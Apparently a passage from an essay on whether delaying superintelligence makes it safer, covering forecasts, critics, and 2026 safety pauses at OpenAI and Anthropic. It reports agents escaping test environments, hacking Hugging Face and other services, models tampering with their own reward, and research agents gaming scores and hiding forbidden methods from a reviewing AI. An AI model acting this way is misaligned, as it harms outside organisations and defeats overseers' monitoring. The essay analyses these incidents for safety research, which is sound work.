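Time alone can't explain such a large difference. To cut transition risk from 50% to 5% in four months, k would have to be about 7, which is 70 times the value in the table. The endings differ because OpenBrain spends those months on alignment. DeepCent has the same four months but spends them trying to keep up.

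The value of k depends on how people use the time. It is close to zero if a company spends an extra year on its next product. Kokotajlo's estimates imply a value not far from the invented one. He thinks that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on people, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. A fall from 50% to 15% over ten years gives a k of about 0.12, though some of that fall comes from parts of the plan other than the extra time, such as making all AI research public.

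Amodei must have a higher value of k in mind. If two years are enough to halve the risk, k is about 0.35, and a two-year delay does as much good as a ten-year delay in the table. But he also says that the right choices could make the risks "very small", which is harder than halving them. At the same rate, it would take six or seven years to bring the risk down to 5% from 50%, and about four years from 20%.

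Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, criticizes this gap between Amodei's aim and the time he asks for. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI to help them. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a sufficient delay probably requires an international agreement.

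The specific measures in Amodei's second essay would delay AI progress by much less than a year. He suggests a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day waiting period. If it kept to this throughout takeoff, Lifland expects delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are median estimates from a model with a wide range of results, but in the illustration even a five-month delay would add less than two percentage points.

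Lifland still welcomes the waiting periods, partly because they would give companies some practice at slowing down. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks slowing down is not enough. He had compared Amodei's first essay to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when the only safe thing to do is stop. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50.

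### What delay costs

Kokotajlo admits that even Plan A would be "playing Russian roulette with everyone", though he thinks the alternatives are worse. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects that comparison and likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone now alive will die without far better medicine, so people who wait for a safer operation may not live to have it. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best date to build it even earlier.

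The illustration can account for deaths during the delay if h also includes a person's own chance of dying each year. This is a rough adaptation, not Bostrom's model, and it assumes that a successful superintelligence would end most deaths. About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, and adding that to h shortens the best delay from 17 years to about 12. For someone around 80, with a 5% chance of dying each year, the best delay is just under three years. Anyone whose yearly chance of dying is above 9% would do best with no delay. Old and ill people therefore have reason to want superintelligence sooner than younger, healthier people should.

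Waiting for superintelligence would do less harm if medicine improved a great deal in the meantime. Alexander, who thinks preventing technological progress has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make, supports Plan A partly for this reason. He expects its top-expert AIs to cure cancer by 2035.

Bostrom's result also depends on whose interests count. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to include an analysis from an impersonal point of view, which would have meant minimising the risk to humanity's survival, but left it out because the paper was already so long. From that point of view, he argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because so many people could live in the future. By that reasoning, the gain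 in the table would easily justify a ten-year delay.

Ord's argument about progress also affects how much humanity loses from a delay. If humanity will end on a fixed date, perhaps because of an asteroid, each year of delay permanently loses a year of better life. But if humanity's own technology causes the end, delaying everything also postpones the end, so humanity gets the lost year back later.

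For many of the parameter values he tries, Bostrom finds that the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

### The case for arriving early and then going slowly

OpenAI's strategy of an early arrival followed by a slow takeoff rests on a similar idea. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the argument, though its two writers don't fully accept it. They agree that a late arrival with an equally slow takeoff would be even safer, but they worry that people can't have both, because waiting may make the eventual takeoff faster.

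One reason is that if governments banned large training runs for ten years while chip factories kept running, developers would have an enormous amount of unused computing power when the ban ended, and AI could then improve in sudden jumps. The other reason is that coordination might become harder. When the essay appeared, there were only a handful of leading companies, all Western and most openly worried about AI risk. Later there might be more companies, in more countries, with less interest in safety.

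The essay also argues that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. During takeoff, researchers can test their ideas on powerful systems, governments can respond to capabilities they have seen, and ordinary people can get used to living with AI. It could therefore make sense to give up several months now to gain fewer months later. One reader guessed that the trade might be six months for three, in which case a month during takeoff would have to be worth at least twice as much for the trade to be worthwhile.

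Plan A tries to address the worry about hardware with an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction. If the agreement collapsed, the countries would destroy the datacentres they had built since signing it, so that a new race would start with about as much compute as the old one. Plan A also places most of the delay after AI has reached the level of top experts, when researchers would have very capable systems to study. The AI Futures Project and supporters of short timelines therefore largely agree about which months are most valuable.

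Another reader of the *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* essay objected that no company can choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. A company can choose to reach AGI early, but if the takeoff is then fast, it will have lost the earlier months and gained nothing in return. By Amodei's account, AI has been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer of 2026. Anyone who wanted to hurry through the early years to have more time at this stage should now favour slowing down.

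## The view that the scenarios agree because they share premises

Most people who argue about delay expect superintelligence and disagree about when the world should build it. Some critics, however, think *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* both lead to superintelligence because the AI Futures Project assumed it would come. They therefore see the agreement between the two scenarios as evidence of what the group believes, not of where AI is going.

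The complaint is fair but limited. Largely the same people wrote both scenarios, so the agreement between them isn't independent confirmation of the shared ending. That ending may still be right, though. Critics also have to show which premises produce it and why anyone should doubt those premises.

### Four premises in both scenarios

Both scenarios rely on four assumptions:

1. Superintelligence is feasible, and companies could build it within years instead of generations.
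2. AI can take over AI research, and progress then accelerates.
3. Capability turns quickly into power, so the best AI can soon transform an economy, win a war or take control of the world.
4. The United States and China dominate AI, and their decisions largely settle the matter for everyone else.

The alternatives to Plan A share these premises. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, summarises them as sabotaging China's AI projects, using the American lead to work on safety, racing, or shutting everything down. All are responses to a superintelligence that somebody could otherwise build soon. One reader of Scott Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten wished the group had spent more time on a world in which AI self-improvement stalls. Alexander himself writes that he is wrong about everything if the world is only on track for "a few cool gee-whiz AI innovations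 in the 2040s".

Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts support the scenarios' premises about capability better than the premise that capability quickly becomes power. In 2021 he described what AI would look like in 2026. His critics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call his technical predictions eerily accurate in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), but they say his predictions about AI's effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he conceded in a podcast.

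### How much automated research would help

Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* agrees that AI will eventually automate AI research, but thinks the scenario exaggerates how much this would speed up progress. In the analysis behind *AI 2027*, the leading company has computing power equal to 20 million H100s, a standard AI chip, in 2027. It uses 6% of that to run 200,000 automated coders and 25% for experiments. The review calculates that this leaves each coder the equivalent of only 25 chips for experiments.

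Researchers at real laboratories already complain that they run out of compute before they run out of ideas. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so one source told the reviewer that laboratories test a new design at 10 or 12 model sizes before using it. More coders would lengthen the queue for experiments. In the forecast behind *AI 2027*, the extra coders speed up research about fivefold, whereas the reviewer expects research to go anywhere from 20% faster to three times as fast.

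Kokotajlo and colleagues do allow for scarce compute, so the dispute is about how much it matters. The criticism also affects when advanced AI arrives more than what it can eventually do. The reviewer thinks a superhuman coder could arrive anytime from 2027 to 2035, and that progress could become extremely quick once AI has much better research ideas than people. A reader could accept the whole criticism and still expect the fast and slow scenarios to reach similar capabilities.

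The reviewer's objection to the story's arms race matters more for the end state. American officials in the story are jubilant at the chance to beat China. The reviewer thinks real governments would be frightened, because a country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent might act before that happens. Both sides would then want to verify what the other had. If so, they might reach a settlement without the good luck it takes in the scenarios.

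### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject more of the premises. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) happened to appear two weeks after *AI 2027*. It argues that AI is a tool, that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its largest effects will take decades. They still consider AI important, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

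They separate stages that forecasters often treat as one. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into applications. People and firms adopt the applications, and organisations, laws and habits slowly change to suit them. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and a breakthrough in methods does little to speed up the others.

Electricity shows how slow the last stage can be. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor didn't help factory owners much until they rearranged their factories around the production line and changed how they trained and organised workers. That took nearly 40 years from the opening of Thomas Edison's first central generating station.

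Safety concerns slow the process further where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 cases where statistical predictions about individuals, such as who might commit a crime, were used to make decisions about them, and found that most still relied on techniques several decades old.

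Some knowledge comes only from acting in the world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar process, but it took over two decades because a mistake could kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect learning to be slow in drug trials and economic policy too, where they think societies won't and shouldn't let AI run experiments as fast as it can.

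They also doubt that AI will make human labour unnecessary all at once. When machines take over a task, it becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines can't yet do, which would increasingly consist of supervising AI. Korinek and Suh's model similarly assumes that people never run out of tasks, but they show that wages can still collapse if automation moves too fast.

On this view there is no final state for scenarios to converge on. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with much more advanced AI than today's, but they don't claim that progress stops there and say they don't know what follows. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but couldn't have predicted computers. When the *AI 2027* group presses them to describe 2035 or 2045, they reply that forecasting by scenario makes sense only within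 that group's worldview. They think people and institutions could still bring about radically different futures, including one like *AI 2027*.

This is a good answer to anyone who claims to know the ending, but it doesn't support the claim that a slower path ends better. It also leaves them without a plan for the world beyond their horizon. That is reasonable if the horizon is decades away, because people would see the change coming, but it would be a serious gap if the horizon were five years away.

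The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible, and that people can control AI well enough without aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that Alexander's response talks past them. They had made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander answered that evolution never optimised humans for forecasting. But Narayanan and Kapoor count a person's tools as part of that person's ability, and think a well-equipped team already comes close to the limit of what anyone can predict.

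### What the two sides wrote together

In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article by Narayanan and Kapoor with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. The article grew partly out of a workshop that July, where some of the five spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

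They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans at virtually everything, only faster and more cheaply. They all agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, which they think will probably not happen before 2029. They also think the world in early 2029 will probably still look much as it did when they wrote. AI could beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none of them would be very surprised if it still sometimes failed to book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

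They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, that today's AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that outsiders should audit developers. They all think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen |
|---|---|---|
| How could strong AGI come about? | Through a long process of learning from the real world | Through AI companies automating their own research |
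| When? | Not soon. People will still beat AI at many jobs for at least 50 years | Median years of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively |
| What do benchmark scores show? | Little about whether AI can take over the job | Some are important evidence of how close automated AI research is |
| What would keep advanced AI safe? | Several kinds of control, with alignment as a help | Mainly alignment, because other controls will probably fail as AI becomes superhuman |

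The two sides also agree about what would follow if the premise were true. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI in the next decade would not be normal, and that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. They think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as machines now do most physical work. The two sides therefore come closest on eventual capability but remain far apart on control, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep directing the machines.

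Even the best-known sceptics stop defending an ordinary future once they grant strong AGI by about 2030, which supports the charge that the scenarios' shared premises determine their ending. The argument could be settled by evidence about how AI research and the economy respond to better AI, rather than by more scenarios written from the same premises.

### The sceptics' position in 2026

In July 2026, Narayanan updated the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul. He still thinks the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. He and Kapoor had acknowledged in 2025 that they were more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happened.

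He takes the companies' plans for self-improving AI seriously, but says the phrase could mean very different things. An AI might generate many small changes to its own design, test them automatically and keep the ones that work. Researchers have had simpler systems of that kind for years. Or an AI might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI. He expects quick gains in things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and much slower gains in creativity, which nobody knows how to test well.

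He argues that even full self-improvement wouldn't automatically produce superintelligence, because some of the obstacles are outside the laboratory. Clinical trials of a new treatment often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. Hospitals and factories could therefore change slowly, as Narayanan expects, even if Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

Narayanan's best recent evidence concerns reliability. His team compared models released over about two years by three leading companies. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An AI agent that completes 70% of tasks might always succeed at the same 70%, and a firm could then safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail at any task three times in ten, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. The usual benchmarks don't distinguish between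 these two cases.

He also argues that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job. Engineers still have to decide what to build and answer for what they release, and this work may be growing as coding gets cheaper. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor summarize early evidence from two case studies that, as of August 2026, AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. This bears on the premise about automated research, but two cases can't show how long the limitation will last.

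Mowshowitz thinks slow diffusion is the best criticism of Plan A's economic forecasts, which he suspects are too optimistic. But he doesn't think slower growth would change what governments should do, and he expects that once AI is advanced enough, diffusion won't be an obstacle for long. A reader who works on deploying AI disagreed, writing that liability, procurement and unwritten knowledge still take a lot of human effort. New firms built around AI could replace the old ones, but in the past that has taken decades.

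*AI 2027* answers this by having governments create special economic zones and waive the rules. That would remove many of the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe, though not all, since a medicine still needs time to work in a patient. So capability turns quickly into power in the story partly because politicians allow it, and they might decide otherwise.

### Defences that stand still

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, says little about the dates in *My response to AI 2027*. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Even in its race ending, people cure cancer and ageing by 2029, and he thinks a world that can do that should also be much harder to kill.

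He starts with the biological attack that ends the story. He suggests that cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant infection tests by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission about 18-fold, enough to stop even measles from spreading. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to install the sensors, lamps and filters needed. The defences needn't be perfect, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter a powerful AI from trying it.

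Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. If everyone has AI that finds software flaws, developers can remove the flaws before releasing a program. He says that if millions of superintelligent copies still couldn't write secure code, superintelligence must be less powerful than the scenario supposes. People facing a superhuman persuader would have their own AI to help them, and it would be only slightly less clever than the persuader.

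Buterin admits that his argument fails if one AI controls every country's security, can hack everyone's defences at once, or can persuade people not to defend themselves. The first of these is close to what happens in *AI 2027*, where Consensus-1 replaces both countries' systems, so no independent second-strongest AI remains. His argument therefore works better against the idea that this ending is nearly inevitable than against the story itself. Whether the leading AI could easily eliminate everyone else is, in his words, "a knob whose position is very much up for debate", and he thinks people can act to change it.

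He still wants to slow down. He writes that superintelligence would be safer in ten years than in three, and safer again in 30, because people would have longer to prepare. This reason for delay doesn't depend on solving alignment. It also counts against helping one well-meaning company or country to win quickly, since nobody could resist a single dominant AI if it turned out to be misaligned.

Later work by the AI Futures Project partly addresses his criticism. Its 2026 rewrite of *AI 2027* gives the leading company two close rivals, and Plan A makes research public. Mowshowitz reports that Buterin welcomed the plan's openness. Mowshowitz agrees with Buterin that defensive technology is worth building but doesn't think it would be enough against superintelligence.

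### Two intuitions about superintelligence

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, found Plan A so implausible that he hardly knew where to begin. Mowshowitz quotes him as seeing "an epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and those who, like him, don't. Lee thinks each side finds its own view so intuitive that it struggles to believe the other is serious.

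Mowshowitz thinks Lee is wrong, but admits that he hasn't found an argument that persuades people like Lee. He also says that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A and say so plainly. This concedes that the case for the plan depends on superintelligence coming soon.

Mowshowitz defends the fourth premise less convincingly. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped to improve Plan A, thinks it puts too much weight on a race between the United States and China, and expects other disruptions. Mowshowitz answers that people in Washington talk about a race and would dismiss a scenario that left it out. That is a good reason to mention the race in a document meant to persuade them, but it isn't evidence that the two countries will decide the outcome.

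Acting on the wrong premises would be harmful. In a passage quoted by a reader of Astral Codex Ten, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why compromise is difficult. Restricting who can have powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but would concentrate the market if AI is a normal technology. Open models would make the market less concentrated, but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. In May 2026 they made a longer case for resilience in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which describes the drawbacks of extraordinary measures and suggests ways for society to withstand attacks and accidents without them.

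Buterin doesn't know which world he lives in. He suggests that both sides agree now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Each side could accept the deal because it expects to be proved right. One sceptical reader of Alexander's post offered similar terms, including AI-driven economic growth above 10% a year. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour it, since people have already ignored many supposed red lines. Unemployment would also be a late warning if AI takes off inside a laboratory before it reaches the wider economy.

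### How Kahn and Shell wrote scenarios

Forecasters outside AI have long worried about scenarios that differ only in the most obvious variable. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, used scenarios in the 1950s and 1960s to think through how a nuclear war might begin and what might follow. Pierre Wack and his colleagues at the oil company Shell adapted the method for business in the early 1970s.

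In *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985), Wack saw little value in scenarios that assigned high and low values to a familiar uncertainty, such as the price of oil, because managers learned nothing from them about what moved the price. He wanted planners to study the driving forces, such as what oil-producing governments wanted, and to separate what was already bound to happen from what was still open. For example, after heavy monsoon rain in the upper Ganges, a flood downstream is certain to follow within days.

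Shell's planners also wrote out the comfortable future that many managers expected, in which cheap oil kept flowing. They showed that this future would require three miracles at once, which let the managers see what they had been assuming.

By Wack's standard, a fast and a slow route to superintelligence are a little like a high and a low oil price. The comparison is partly unfair to *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, which also vary what governments do and whether alignment succeeds. But both take the arrival of superintelligence as given. Scenarios written in Shell's manner would also vary how much AI speeds up AI research and how readily institutions adopt it. One of them would describe highly capable AI in laboratories and an economy that had barely changed, a possibility that neither *AI 2027* nor *AI 2040* explores.

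### Scenarios by other authors

Several groups outside the AI Futures Project have written scenarios that differ in pace, so comparing those scenarios is a rough test of whether the common ending comes from shared premises.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, asked its expert panel how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030. The panel consists of a few hundred computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform much. In the rapid one, it outperforms any human software engineer, compresses years of research into weeks and develops new cancer treatments by itself. On average, the experts gave the rapid scenario about a 23% chance and the slow one about 28%, leaving roughly half for the moderate one.

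The institute then asked how each pace of progress would affect the American economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), economists expected rapid progress to reduce the share of adults in the labour force from about 62% to about 55% by 2050, well below their forecast for slower progress. Yet they expected even rapid progress to raise economic growth to no more than about 4% a year, whereas growth reaches about 85% under Plan A.

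Much of that gap comes from the third premise. The economists were asked to assume extremely capable AI, and they still expected it to change the economy much more slowly than the AI Futures Project does. They may be relying too much on past technologies, none of which could replace a scientist. But their answers show that informed people can accept rapid progress in capability without accepting the rest of the scenario.

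*Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (OECD, 2026) sorts scenarios for the period to 2030 into four groups, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD considers all four plausible. The scenarios end at very different levels of capability, partly because they are defined by their pace and the slower ones have no time to catch up by 2030.

The UK Government Office for Science came closer to Shell's method in its 2023 scenarios, which varied AI's capability and safety, who owns and can use it, how widely people use it, and relations between countries. Two of the five scenarios, all set in 2030, contain very advanced AI. In one, powerful open models are available to almost anyone and cause serious harm. In the other, a large company appears to have built AGI, and people are unsure whether it is safe. In another of the five, AI falls short of expectations.

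These sets diverge more on capability than *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* do, and the British sets also diverge on who holds power. But a scenario that stops in 2030 can't show whether the slower worlds would reach the same place in 2045. A 2050 horizon is better because it leaves 20 years for the effects of rapid progress to appear, and ten years after superintelligence arrives in Plan A. However, the economists' forecasts for 2050 cover growth and work, not whether people could still switch the machines off.

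## Whether extra time is turned into safer AI

Delay makes superintelligence safer only if people use the time to reduce the danger. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their most advanced work after safety problems. These interruptions give a first look at what developers do with extra time. Most of them affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded when it succeeds at a task.

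| When in 2026 | Company | What prompted it | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Faulty training tasks were multiplying faster than staff could check them | Changes to the tasks used in reinforcement learning | About a month |
| July–August | OpenAI | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
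| Until 28 August | OpenAI | The same attack, and signs that a new model was dangerously good at hacking | Its largest planned training run | Longer than the two weeks |
| July–August | Anthropic | Its models entered real computer systems without permission during tests | Cybersecurity tests and the riskier training tasks | Several weeks, and longer for some tasks |
| September | OpenAI | A research model got onto the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |

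### OpenAI's summer pause

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a cybersecurity test. They broke out of the test environment and, Fortune (2026) reported, hacked four other services. OpenAI was also preparing a model called Astra, which it thought might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), these two developments led the company to slow down.

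OpenAI first stopped every run in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let each one restart after checking it. The two-week halt to reinforcement learning followed the same attack. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the largest planned run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experiments were still on hold at the start of September.

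OpenAI used the time to cut risky work off from the internet, so that a single breach wouldn't be enough to let a model out. It also extended its monitoring, which had focused on the work it thought most dangerous, to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its strongest models use tools. Staff are supposed to stop the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company that felt it was losing a race might be tempted to use that computing power for something else.

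Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. The pause explains little of this improvement. OpenAI attributes Astra's good behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed the earliest stage of its training.

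Another OpenAI episode allows a fairer comparison. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model built for very long tasks, then suspended access after the model failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI added monitoring and replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. The pause clearly produced an improvement, although a replay can only test for failures that someone has already seen.

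### The September pause and the shelved release

About three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run under stricter rules, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training again. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after having teams of AI agents try to escape its research environment. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, escaped, and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and says the agents found no escape route that an agent could easily have used without OpenAI's monitors detecting it.

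The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found several more weaknesses during a trial review. One could have let agents act unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified the fixes. The Hugging Face attack was one of many incidents. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

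In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model it had just released. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company wasn't satisfied with how well the update stayed within its authorised tasks, or with how it told users what it had done. On 1 September, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for staying within its authorised scope. Either the company raised its standard during the month, or further training undid part of the improvement. If further training was the cause, developers may have to fix this behaviour again in each new version.

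OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The shelving therefore delayed the next version by less than two months.

### What Anthropic repaired

In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task properly. By spring, its staff were creating training tasks faster than they could check them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze all changes to those tasks in April and rebuilt the system that manages them. Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the tasks and fixed those before putting them back.

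During the same period, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. This is a good model for a longer slowdown because the length of the interruption depends on results rather than a fixed date.

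But the work did not cover the tests that outside organisations ran on Anthropic's models. In July the company reported three incidents in which its models had gained access to real systems during these tests, partly because someone had left an internet connection open. A few days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing. Anthropic then paused cybersecurity tests and riskier training while it built a monitor that could block dangerous actions as they happened. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August.

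Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had said in mid-August that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Anthropic reconciled this position with the interruptions by pausing only particular kinds of work.

To find out whether the faulty tasks mattered, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found easy to cheat on. In simulations, this model broke out of its environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before that training, and several that Anthropic had released, did nothing as bad. The April freeze therefore dealt with a real cause of dangerous behaviour. The experiment doesn't show how much safer the freeze made the released models, because they never trained on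 such a high concentration of faulty tasks. Anthropic says that cheating during training isn't the only cause of misalignment.

### Alignment research done by AI

Kokotajlo's case for a ten-year delay depends partly on AIs doing much of the safety research. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested a narrow version of that idea. They asked AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models:

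- agreeing with a user's false beliefs
- saying things it knows to be false when under pressure
- making claims that its source doesn't support
- sounding certain when it isn't
- obeying harmful requests that use a trick to get past its safeguards
- following instructions hidden in the material it is reading
- acquiring power it doesn't need
- satisfying the letter of a goal instead of what the user wants
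- revealing private information
- treating people differently because of their demographic group

Five agents worked in parallel on each problem. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the outcome on three to five public tests and posted the scores where the other agents could see them. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

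The score for each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training had closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 60% to 90% had therefore closed 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the tests using a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero. An ordinary average would have given it 53%. To score well, the agents had to change the behaviour itself, not just the answers to one test. They also couldn't copy a stronger model's answers, use the test questions or noticeably damage the model's other abilities.

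The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the problem, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on an extra test the agents didn't know about. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with experience of AI safety research, covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't fair. The people had up to eight hours but couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

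In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72% of it.

### What the ten problems leave out

The ten problems are faults that researchers have already described and can measure in a short test. Some of them, such as deception and seeking power, would matter a great deal in a superintelligence. But a small model that lies under pressure is very different from a capable one that hides its goals for months, so success with the small model is only weak evidence about the capable one. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning, the stage where Anthropic found much of its trouble.

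The results suggest that known, measurable faults don't need ten years of work. If agents can make good progress on them in two days, extra years would mainly help with problems that have no quick test. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and that studying them may take many long runs. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, where researchers get faster feedback. A long delay would help with this, because slow experiments take time no matter how many AI researchers are available.

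Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 cases of cheating by the agents in 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of them the agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, but in some it tried to disguise a forbidden method from the AI that reviewed its plans. None of the study's reported results came from these attempts. Chen and colleagues add that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so agents that tried harder might be more difficult to catch.

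A larger worry is that AIs doing safety research could make honest mistakes that nobody notices. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from two other possible failures, in which the AIs might sabotage the work or they and their human colleagues might find no solution. If they found no solution, people would at least know that they had failed. But much alignment research depends on judgement that is hard to check, so the AIs could produce a convincing argument with a serious error in it. People would then build superintelligence because they wrongly believed it was safe.

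More time doesn't automatically make AI safer. If human and AI reviewers share the same blind spots, ten years of research could make them more confident in conclusions that are still wrong. Delay would help if people spent part of it looking for independent ways to check the research, which is harder to automate than the research itself.

### Monitoring that gets harder

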